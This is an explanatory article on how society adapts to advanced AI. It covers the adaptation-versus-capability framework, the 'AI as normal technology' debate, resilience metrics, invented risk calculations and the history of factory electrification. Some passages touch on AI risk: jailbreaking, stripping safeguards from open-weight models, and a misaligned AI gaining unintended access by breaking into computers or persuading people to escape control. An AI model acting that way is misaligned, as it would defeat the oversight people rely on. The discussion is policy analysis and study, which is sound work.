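# Societal adaptation as a determinant of whether advanced AI goes well

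## What does it mean for a society to adapt to AI?

A society adapts to artificial intelligence (AI) when its people, firms and governments change their habits, rules and defences in response to what AI systems can do. A bank, for example, adapts when it stops accepting a familiar voice on the phone as proof of identity because software can now imitate voices. Climate policymakers and disaster planners have long used the idea of adaptation. AI policy researchers borrowed it to describe the part of managing AI that happens outside the systems themselves. Some of them hold that this part will do more than the technology's own properties to determine whether advanced AI goes well.

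### Changing the model or changing what surrounds it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Later work builds on this definition. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software. Suppose a program with that skill is already on thousands of laptops. Faster software repairs, backup power for hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the electricity grid would all count as adaptation, because each reduces the damage without removing the program from any laptop. A measure that only makes an attack less likely also counts, because it too lowers the expected harm.

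Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation from capability-modifying interventions, measures that change which capabilities developers build or who gets them. For example, a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, release it in stages, or keep it on its own servers and cut off customers who break the rules. Nonproliferation, a policy of limiting how many actors can obtain a dangerous AI capability, is also a capability-modifying intervention.

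Jamie Bernardi and colleagues compare this with a distinction in climate policy. Cutting emissions tackles warming at its source, while adaptation deals with the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi's plain-language companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives flood defences and a change of crops as examples of adaptation. Governments do both at once, and an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite put adaptation at 27% of all climate finance. They want AI policy to combine the two approaches in a similar way, and the main worry they state is that readers will take the paper as a reason to relax controls on models.

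The parallel with climate change is inexact in two ways. How carbon dioxide leads to flooding is fairly well understood, but AI's role in a given harm is often indirect and hard to trace, as the paper notes. AI can also help people protect themselves from the harms it contributes to, which carbon dioxide cannot do. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them.

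### Why safer models are not enough

One reason to want adaptation as well is that a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, according to Bernardi and colleagues, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. The pattern has continued. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the models available to the public are at most a few months behind the most capable ones in existence, known as frontier models. This is partly because some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters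 so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them.

This argument concerns a fixed level of capability, and it is weaker against rules that always target the most advanced models. A government could keep supervising the few companies that have those models, and Bernardi and colleagues grant that controls based on relative performance may stay workable. But these controls would not restrict older capabilities that small firms, and perhaps one day individuals, can reproduce.

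Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them. Anyone who has a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and people without the parameters can sometimes get around the safeguards with a cleverly written request, which is called jailbreaking. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

The remaining reason, which would hold even if every safeguard worked, is that restricting a capability restricts its good uses along with its bad ones. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a vaccine. A society that can guard laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA has less need to restrict models in this way. How much less depends on how good the screening is, which this general argument doesn't establish.

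### The five steps from a capability to its harm

Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person, usually to get a password or some other means of access.

A company trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal prose (development). The model becomes available to many people, including a criminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to write tailored messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee believes one of the messages, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result (impact).

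Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion, for example by making the model refuse to write the messages or by keeping the criminal from getting an account. Adaptation acts on the steps after that, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts adaptive interventions by the step each is meant to prevent.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can prosecute phishers visibly enough to deter others. Military strategists call these two approaches deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Prison sentences count as avoidance even though they come after the crime, because their main effect is to discourage future criminals who expect to be punished.

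Defence means making the messages fail once they arrive. Staff training, spam filters and software that flags suspicious messages all help. The company can also limit its most sensitive files to very few people and require a colleague's approval each time one of them opens a file, so that a single stolen password gives an attacker little access. Whether such defences keep up depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

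Remedy starts once the criminal has broken in. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones, leaving the buyer unsure which to trust. Weapon designs also tend to require know-how that nobody has written down, so a government can give engineers who have it less reason to work for the buyer. For cases where the criminal wants money rather than secrets, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds insurance and compensation for the victims. In principle, a remedy can fully offset the harm. For example, a worker who loses a job to AI but receives more in compensation than the job paid is better off, at least financially.

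The boundaries between the steps are partly a matter of choice. An analyst concerned with all break-ins, for example, would start from the break-in and work backwards to its possible causes, including phishing and disloyal employees. The same scheme fits quite different threats. For forged videos in an election campaign, Bernardi and colleagues list criminal penalties and checks that an account holder is human (avoidance), records of where footage came from (defence), and in extreme cases a new vote (remedy), a step that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all taken. They also apply the scheme to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter, though its fit there is more open to dispute. They offer all of these measures as prompts for brainstorming and make no claim about which are worthwhile.

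### Available is not the same as in use

In the five-step scheme, a capability has diffused once various users can access it. Scholars of technology usually use "diffusion" to mean something slower. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes diffusion from invention, innovation and adoption. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. A reviewer of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the sequence with lawyers: someone creates a new language model, someone else builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms then have to be persuaded to adopt the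 tool.

Diffusion, the process by which a technology comes into wide use, can require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. A free product can become available worldwide in a day, but its users may still need years to rearrange their work around it.

The gap between availability and use affects attackers and defenders differently. As Kapoor and Narayanan observe, an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. One person with a capable model is enough. A hospital defending itself has to budget for, test and install new software. Slow diffusion is therefore no protection in itself, and it adds to the danger when defenders are slow to adopt. The "adaptation buffer" that Helen Toner describes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* depends on availability. It is the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming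 and that capability becoming widely available.

### Adapting for gain, and adapting without a plan

Adapting to AI includes taking advantage of its benefits as well as avoiding its harms, though most writing on the subject is about harms. The *Glossary* (2019) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, counts as adaptation any adjustment made to "moderate harm or exploit beneficial opportunities". Bernardi and colleagues accept this wider meaning but set the benefits aside. Narayanan and Kapoor pay more attention to the benefits. They recommend training workers and opening up government data, and they point out that regulation can speed up the adoption of a technology. For example, the US ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online commerce. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration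 set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly afterwards.

Adaptation can also happen without anyone planning it. Pedestrians, for example, became more careful on their own as cars became more common. Speed limits and road-safety campaigns were planned, and Bernardi and colleagues credit them with part of the fall in pedestrian deaths. They expect a similar mixture of planned and unplanned adaptation to AI, because some will happen by default but not enough.

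Timing is separate from planning. A reactive measure follows a harm, and an anticipatory one precedes it. A hospital that rewrites its security rules after an attack has planned its response, but the response is still reactive. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, acted in anticipation when they funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Anticipatory measures may waste money if the forecast is wrong, but waiting is worse if the first serious harm is very large or cannot be undone.

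### The adaptation cycle and resilience

AI capabilities keep changing, so a society has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe this process as a repeating cycle of three steps.

First, somebody identifies and assesses the risks. The information can come from reports of large training runs before a model exists, tests for dangerous capabilities before its release, data on who is using it and for what, and records of incidents. Earlier information leaves more time to act but is less certain.

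The next step is to look for responses and judge which are worth having. Sometimes the right response does not exist yet and has to be invented, as the airbag was. Researchers then have to use modelling or trials to estimate what a measure would cost and how much legitimate activity it would impede.

The last step is to put the chosen measures in place and check whether they work, which leads back to assessing the remaining risk. Understanding a risk does not ensure that a society acts on it quickly. Effective measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. The paper attributes such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. Its example of poor coordination is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which by 2024 had not received frontier models for testing before their release, reportedly in part because dealing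 with similar institutes in several countries was difficult.

They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to run this cycle. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a nearly identical list. The broader definition is more useful because a country could be excellent at studying risks and drafting responses and still lose the use of its hospitals for a month in the first big attack.

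The two meanings can conflict. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) distinguish coping capacity, the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock, from adaptive capacity, the policies that change a society's exposure in the longer term. A hospital can cope by restoring its old system from backups, but to adapt it may have to discard that system. The framework also covers vulnerability, meaning background conditions such as heavy reliance on digital services, and includes proposed indicators for all three. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, they found gaps, for instance in stockpiles for health emergencies, but they could not say whether the country's resilience was adequate because there was no agreed standard for judging it.

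Evidence that particular measures work is also limited. Bengio and colleagues report that some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but that most have little concrete evidence to support them in the context of AI. This weakens any simple comparison with safeguards on models. Safeguards have a long record of known failures partly because many people have tried to break them, and few adaptive measures have been tested in a comparable way.

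Climate research also has terms for the limits of adaptation. The IPCC's *Glossary* to its sixth assessment calls a limit soft when options may exist but are not currently available, and hard when no adaptive action can avoid an intolerable risk. Both could apply to AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If the result were a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years, a government that needs several years for one turn of the cycle would reach a soft limit, because good responses might exist but would not be available to it in time. Misalignment, where an AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, could produce a hard limit if it led to a loss of control, because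 the people who are supposed to run the cycle would no longer be able to.

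## Why might adaptation matter more than the technology itself?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for putting adaptation first. They think capabilities matter, and they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to keep improving. But they argue that its effects depend mostly on what people do once a capability exists, and that people have more time and more ways to act than predictions of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) suggest.

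### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2025 states a worldview and does not try to prove a single proposition. They condensed it later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Set out in steps, the case runs roughly like this:

1. The benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when companies develop it.
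2. A long chain of events lies between a new capability and its effects on society. Someone has to build products, people and firms have to adopt them, and institutions have to change. Each stage has its own speed limit.
3. Whether a capability does harm depends on the context of its use, which the model often cannot see. The main defences therefore have to lie downstream of the model.
4. Many limits on the power of an AI system lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.
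5. People and institutions can act at many points along the chain.

How AI turns out depends more on what societies do at the deployment stage than on how fast capabilities advance, and most of the effort should go to that stage.

An unused model harms nobody, so the premise about deployment can look like a truism, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that many readers find the whole thesis close to one. The difficulty is deciding what counts as deployment. A company may use its newest model to write its own software before any customer has seen the model. If this counts, the premise holds, but a single company can then turn capability into effects without most of the outside checks that the rest of the argument relies on.

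The speed limits are easiest to see where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed tests in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. The example of driving applies well to medicine, but less well to work that a computer can check by itself, such as mathematics and much of programming, where an AI system can make mistakes without affecting anyone.

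Narayanan and Kapoor show why context matters with the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The request alone doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a phisher, because the malice lies in the attacker's plan to combine this step with others that look equally innocent. Access to the user's private data would make it easier for the model to distinguish the two, but the data would then be a new target for thieves. This reasoning is strong for skills with many ordinary uses, but weaker for the few requests that are alarming whoever makes them, such as detailed help with making a virus more contagious. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse hinders casual attackers, and object only to treating it as the primary defence.

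Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about outside limits rests on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system that could run a bank has no power over the bank's money until it gets access to the accounts. Fears about loss of control involve two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems power, and the powerful systems then act against human interests. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the ends its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, and they recommend established engineering methods, such as giving each program only the access its task requires and installing circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold.

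Much then depends on whether a very capable system could gain access that nobody meant to give it, by breaking into computers or persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, the limits on such a system will depend more on its own abilities than the premise allows.

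They also make an argument for resilience that holds even if they are wrong about all of this. Experts disagree deeply about AI, and research is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon, so governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. The essay sorts resilience policies into four groups, and three of them should pass this test. Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press, is useful in any case, as are building technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

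The fourth group consists of measures such as releasing open models, making AI widely available to defenders and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these would help if AI resembles earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Some adaptive measures could therefore make things worse in the scenario their critics fear most. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

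### Why slow adoption says little about misuse

Many readers accept only half of this case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) finds that the economic evidence fits the comparison with earlier technologies. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, he notes, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He then asks what would follow if the comparison were wrong, noting that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

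Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay. By their account, he argues that AI's dangers emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous. They reply that they make two separate arguments, and that he accepts one and disputes the other. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because diffusion takes time, as firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators before a capability changes employment. Their view of misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance and on how much resilience a society builds, since a criminal does not need to reorganise a firm before using a capability.

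Evidence for the first argument is therefore not evidence for the second. Ten years of steady employment would not show that hospitals can withstand automated attacks, nor would a wave of successful attacks show that mass unemployment is near. So Thompson can consistently be persuaded about jobs and still worry about weapons. The guide in AI as Normal Technology had already noted that a reader can coherently accept its economic conclusions without accepting its conclusions about safety.

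The guide's case for safety rests mainly on a further claim, that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment. So the view that adaptation matters more than the technology combines at least three claims. The claim about jobs would be wrong if firms learned to reorganise around AI within a year or two. The claim about misuse would be wrong if new capabilities kept helping attackers more than defenders. The claim about control would be wrong if AI systems could acquire power that nobody had granted them.

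### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation. They list four theses. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits. The speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Existing institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform. Managing the risks requires a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment is only one part and resilience is "the most neglected component today".

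STABL's founders place themselves on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that stand between AI and its effects. People at the top left expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. People at the bottom right treat today's professions and organisations as fixed and want the technology to fit them. The founders put STABL at the top right because they take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and they think too few others work there.

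Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One person predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and another replies that finding drugs was never the main obstacle, since clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply, but they also ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and how regulators might work differently. Adaptation here means removing an obstacle to a benefit, which requires changing the institutions that protect patients.

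The chart's horizontal axis conflates how much people have thought about the bottlenecks with whether they believe the bottlenecks will hold. A person may have studied clinical trials closely and still conclude that a superintelligent system would find a way around most of the delay. The chart puts that person in the same corner as someone who has never thought about trials. Charting people's attitudes also can't settle the question in dispute, which is whether the bottlenecks will hold against much more capable AI.

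The claim that adaptation is neglected is easier to check. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* describes known spending on resilience as small compared with investment in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects that safeguard societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical solutions to AI resilience are only one of several causes that money will support. The report attributes the shortfall to how widely the benefits are spread. A safer hospital network helps everyone a little, so no single organisation gains enough to pay for it.

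Kapoor and Narayanan also give a political explanation for why resilience might be neglected. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many local bodies to act together, whereas the executive can restrict AI companies on its own. Voters may also find it satisfying that the burden falls on the firms that created the risk. All this makes neglect plausible, but the figures only compare resilience with the building of AI. The thesis is that resilience is more neglected than other defences, and testing that against alignment would require figures for alignment too.

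### Three things that "determinant" can mean

Calling adaptation the main determinant of how AI turns out may mean that it explains most of the difference between good and bad futures. In this sense, a factor that is the same in every future explains none of the difference, however important it is. A house fire needs oxygen, for example, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house on a street burned down and the next did not. Similarly, if every developer could align AI reliably, alignment would not explain why some futures went better than others, and adaptation might explain most of the difference.

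The claim could also mean that extra effort on adaptation would do more good than the same effort spent elsewhere. That depends on how easily effort can change a factor as well as how much the factor matters. An earthquake's strength explains much of the damage, but nobody can change it, so engineers make buildings sturdier.

The claim may instead be that no future goes well without adaptation. This is the weakest basis for ranking adaptation above the technology, because several conditions can be necessary at once, as adaptation and alignment might be.

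Proponents switch between these meanings. The thesis that organisational change sets the pace is closest to the claim about explanation, although it is about how fast society changes, not whether the change is good. The claim that resilience is neglected is about extra effort. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that adaptation would be enough by itself, and they include alignment in their portfolio.

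### An invented example: attacks on hospitals

Simple arithmetic shows how adaptation could outweigh a large change in technology. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that criminals attack a country's hospitals, and that

yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Yearly harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
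| Before AI | 100 | 0.10 | $10m | $100m |
| With AI, no adaptation | 300 | 0.20 | $10m | $600m |
| With AI and adaptation | 200 | 0.05 | $5m | $50m |

Suppose AI makes cyberattacks on a country cheaper and more effective, so there are three times as many and each is twice as likely to succeed. Harm rises sixfold. The country then adapts. Arrests deter a third of the attempts, faster software repairs cut the success rate by three quarters, and good backups halve the damage from each break-in. The attackers' AI is as capable as before, but harm falls to a twelfth of what it would have been without adaptation, and to half of what it was before AI arrived.

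The effect is this large because the three improvements multiply. Any one of them alone would have left harm higher than before AI, at $400 million a year with only the arrests, $300 million with only the backups, and $150 million with only the repairs.

The example also shows why limiting capabilities can remain worthwhile. If AI had never reached the attackers, the same three measures would have cut the original $100 million in losses to about $8 million. AI therefore multiplies losses by six in the well-adapted country, just as it did in the unprepared one. Adaptation has the larger effect here, but keeping the capability from criminals would still save the well-adapted country about $42 million a year, so it would be worth doing if it cost less than that.

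Using an average loss also hides the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that one successful attack in a thousand causes a $1 trillion disaster. The adapted country suffers ten successful attacks a year, so this risk adds $10 billion to its expected yearly harm, two hundred times the $50 million in the table. Faster repairs would still help, because they make all successful attacks rarer, but backups would hardly matter. The argument for adaptation is strongest for frequent, recoverable harms, because a country can learn from each one and pay for the damage, and much weaker when the first failure could be catastrophic.

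### An invented example: gradual and sudden progress

The larger disagreement is about what kind of world advanced AI will bring. The two camps described it in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicts a sharp acceleration around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement of the kind earlier technologies brought.

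The next table gives made-up probabilities of a good outcome in each of these worlds. "Aligned" means that the most capable AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

| | Strong adaptation | Weak adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual world, aligned AI | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Gradual world, misaligned AI | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Fast takeoff, aligned AI | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Fast takeoff, misaligned AI | 0.10 | 0.05 |

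In the gradual world, adaptation matters nearly twice as much as alignment. Strong adaptation adds 0.35 to the chance of a good outcome if AI is aligned and 0.50 if it is misaligned, an average of 0.425. Alignment adds 0.15 if adaptation is strong and 0.30 if it is weak, an average of 0.225. In the fast takeoff, alignment matters more. It adds 0.80 if adaptation is strong and 0.65 if it is weak, an average of 0.725, while strong adaptation adds 0.20 if AI is aligned and 0.05 if it is misaligned, an average of 0.125.

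How alignment and adaptation interact also depends on the speed of progress. When progress is gradual, adaptation helps most if AI is misaligned, because society has time to notice the trouble and contain it, so each factor partly makes up for the lack of the other. In a fast takeoff, adaptation helps most if AI is aligned. Even a well-prepared society has only a one in ten chance of a good outcome with misaligned AI, so preparation can't do much good unless alignment succeeds.

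A person who is unsure which world is coming can weight the two worlds' averages by their probabilities. If *q* is the probability of the gradual world, the average effect of adaptation is 0.125 + 0.30*q* and that of alignment is 0.725 − 0.50*q*. On these numbers, adaptation has the larger average effect only if the gradual world is more than 75% likely.

That shows only what explains the difference between outcomes, not where extra effort would help most. Even in the fast takeoff, adaptation would be the better use of effort if a given amount of work were more than about six times as likely to produce strong adaptation as to produce aligned AI. Strong adaptation isn't strictly necessary in either world, since aligned AI with weak adaptation still gives a good outcome more often than not. Alignment is close to necessary, but only in the fast takeoff.

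Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to this exercise. In their 2025 essay, they reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. That objection holds against anyone who offers such figures as forecasts, but the table is only meant to show that two people can agree about what adaptation does in each world and still rank it differently because they expect different worlds.

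The claim that adaptation matters more thus depends on the pace of progress, and its defenders partly grant this. In the guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the outside limits would remain. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of that happening by 2028 at 60%.

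### Can anyone measure the capacity to adapt?

In both examples, adaptation is something a country can have more or less of. To test the argument on real countries, researchers would need to measure adaptation. Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework attempts this with a method from disaster research. Nobody can observe resilience directly before a shock, so the method uses indicators that researchers can count and that should correlate with resilience.

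For cyberattacks, an assessor might measure vulnerability by the share of businesses that report incidents, coping capacity by how quickly organisations install software patches, and adaptive capacity by the supply of future security specialists. Some indicators are distant proxies. The prototype uses infant mortality to represent population health, and the number of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals.

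The trial on Australia gives an example of such a profile. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per thousand people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among its businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5% reported cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. Australia came second in the world for disease surveillance on the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' readiness for outbreaks.

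Without an agreed baseline, these figures are hard to interpret. The same index gave Australia 50% for its oversight of research that could be misused and its culture of responsible science, partly because sellers of synthetic DNA did not have to screen orders. That score also placed Australia second in the world, so an assessor could accurately report either excellent performance or a serious gap. A high incident rate is also ambiguous, since it can mean that businesses suffer more attacks or that they are better at noticing them. Gandhi and colleagues did not try to combine the indicators into a single score.

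The framework also leaves out loss of control, because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. It therefore covers attacks by people, where the case for adaptation is strongest, but not the misaligned AI in the second example, where the case is most in doubt.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) applies the framework to companies rather than countries. It assesses how companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, add to or take from the resilience of everyone else. It defines 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt an agent that misbehaves and whether it publishes incidents. A company also adds to vulnerability by spreading its products, since a hospital that depends on an agent suffers when the agent fails.

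The indicators were tested on 21 public documents from Microsoft, which contained 142 relevant passages. Microsoft's coverage was best where resilience suits its product strategy, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity and selling security tools. It was weaker where a commitment might cost money: firm limits set in advance, a duty to shut agents down in an emergency, remedies for people harmed by agents, and open reporting of incidents. Counting passages would not have revealed this pattern, because the indicator for risk thresholds had more passages than almost any other topic, even though firm limits were among the weak points.

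Simons and colleagues caution that they studied only one company, and that they measured what it discloses, which may differ from what it does. They also warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that makes the spread of AI seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. Their case study gives some support for this worry, because Microsoft often passes responsibility for safe use to its customers in its guidance.

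Bengio and colleagues call current efforts at AI resilience "uneven and largely untested" and add that the right measures vary with a country's language, wealth and geography. They also describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. The example shows a problem with adding indicators together, since an index that averaged airports, roads and railways would have overstated the city's recovery by counting airports it could not fully use.

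Researchers have not yet tested whether better scores go with less harm. Simons and colleagues propose comparing their indicators with databases of AI incidents to see whether firms with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. To test countries, researchers would have to score many of them by the same method before a serious attack or outbreak, then compare their losses afterwards.

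## How fast does AI spread through firms and working life?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs depends on AI spreading slowly. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

### What slows firms down

Testing takes time where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor helped list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical formulas, which are simple and so easier to check than complex models, and none used the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The hospital software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs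 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors were already treating.

Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason to expect slow adoption wherever errors are dangerous, with regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforcing the delay. But hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its failures were discovered, so the case also shows that adoption can get ahead of testing.

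Another obstacle is that much of the knowledge people use at work is not written down. An experienced insurance clerk knows which questions customers usually misread and which colleague can approve an exception, but none of this is in a manual. The makers of an AI product have to learn such things sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. Firms may also refuse to share the data that would let other companies benefit from their experience.

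The slowest step may be redesigning the work itself. The standard example is factory electrification. In the essay *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David sought to explain why rapid innovation in computers had brought such disappointing productivity gains, and found a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

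A typical nineteenth-century factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this power source turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

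Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s, engineers began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which was called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the savings were typically less than 1% of those costs.

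The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. With no shafts overhead, owners could place machines in the order the product passed through them, and cranes could travel under the roof. The roof no longer had to support heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, and more of them had a single storey. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

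Engineers knew at the start of the twentieth century what electricity could do for a factory, but electric motors supplied only a quarter of the power for driving machinery in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to the old factories. It did not pay an owner to scrap a working steam-powered mill, and adding motors to one captured only part of the benefit. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Giving each machine its own motor often took five to seven times the motor capacity needed to drive machines in groups, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load.

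When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants around unit drive. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright attribute this acceleration partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labour market. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, real industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% in a decade, and employers began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

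A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing roughly what early factory owners did when they swapped the steam engine for an electric motor. The comparison is a weaker guide to how long the delay will last. Factory owners put off reorganising because buildings and shafting last for decades. A firm reorganising its office work has to change old software, contracts and job descriptions, but it can usually replace these sooner than a factory owner could replace a mill.

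### Do new technologies arrive faster than old ones?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies of the past two centuries took to reach 166 countries. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention, but the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. Later estimates that include more digital and energy technologies put the average at about 41 years and also show the lag shrinking over time.

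This average is a poor forecast for AI. It measures how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention, and it covers poor countries as well as rich ones. A chatbot can reach most countries on the day it is released.

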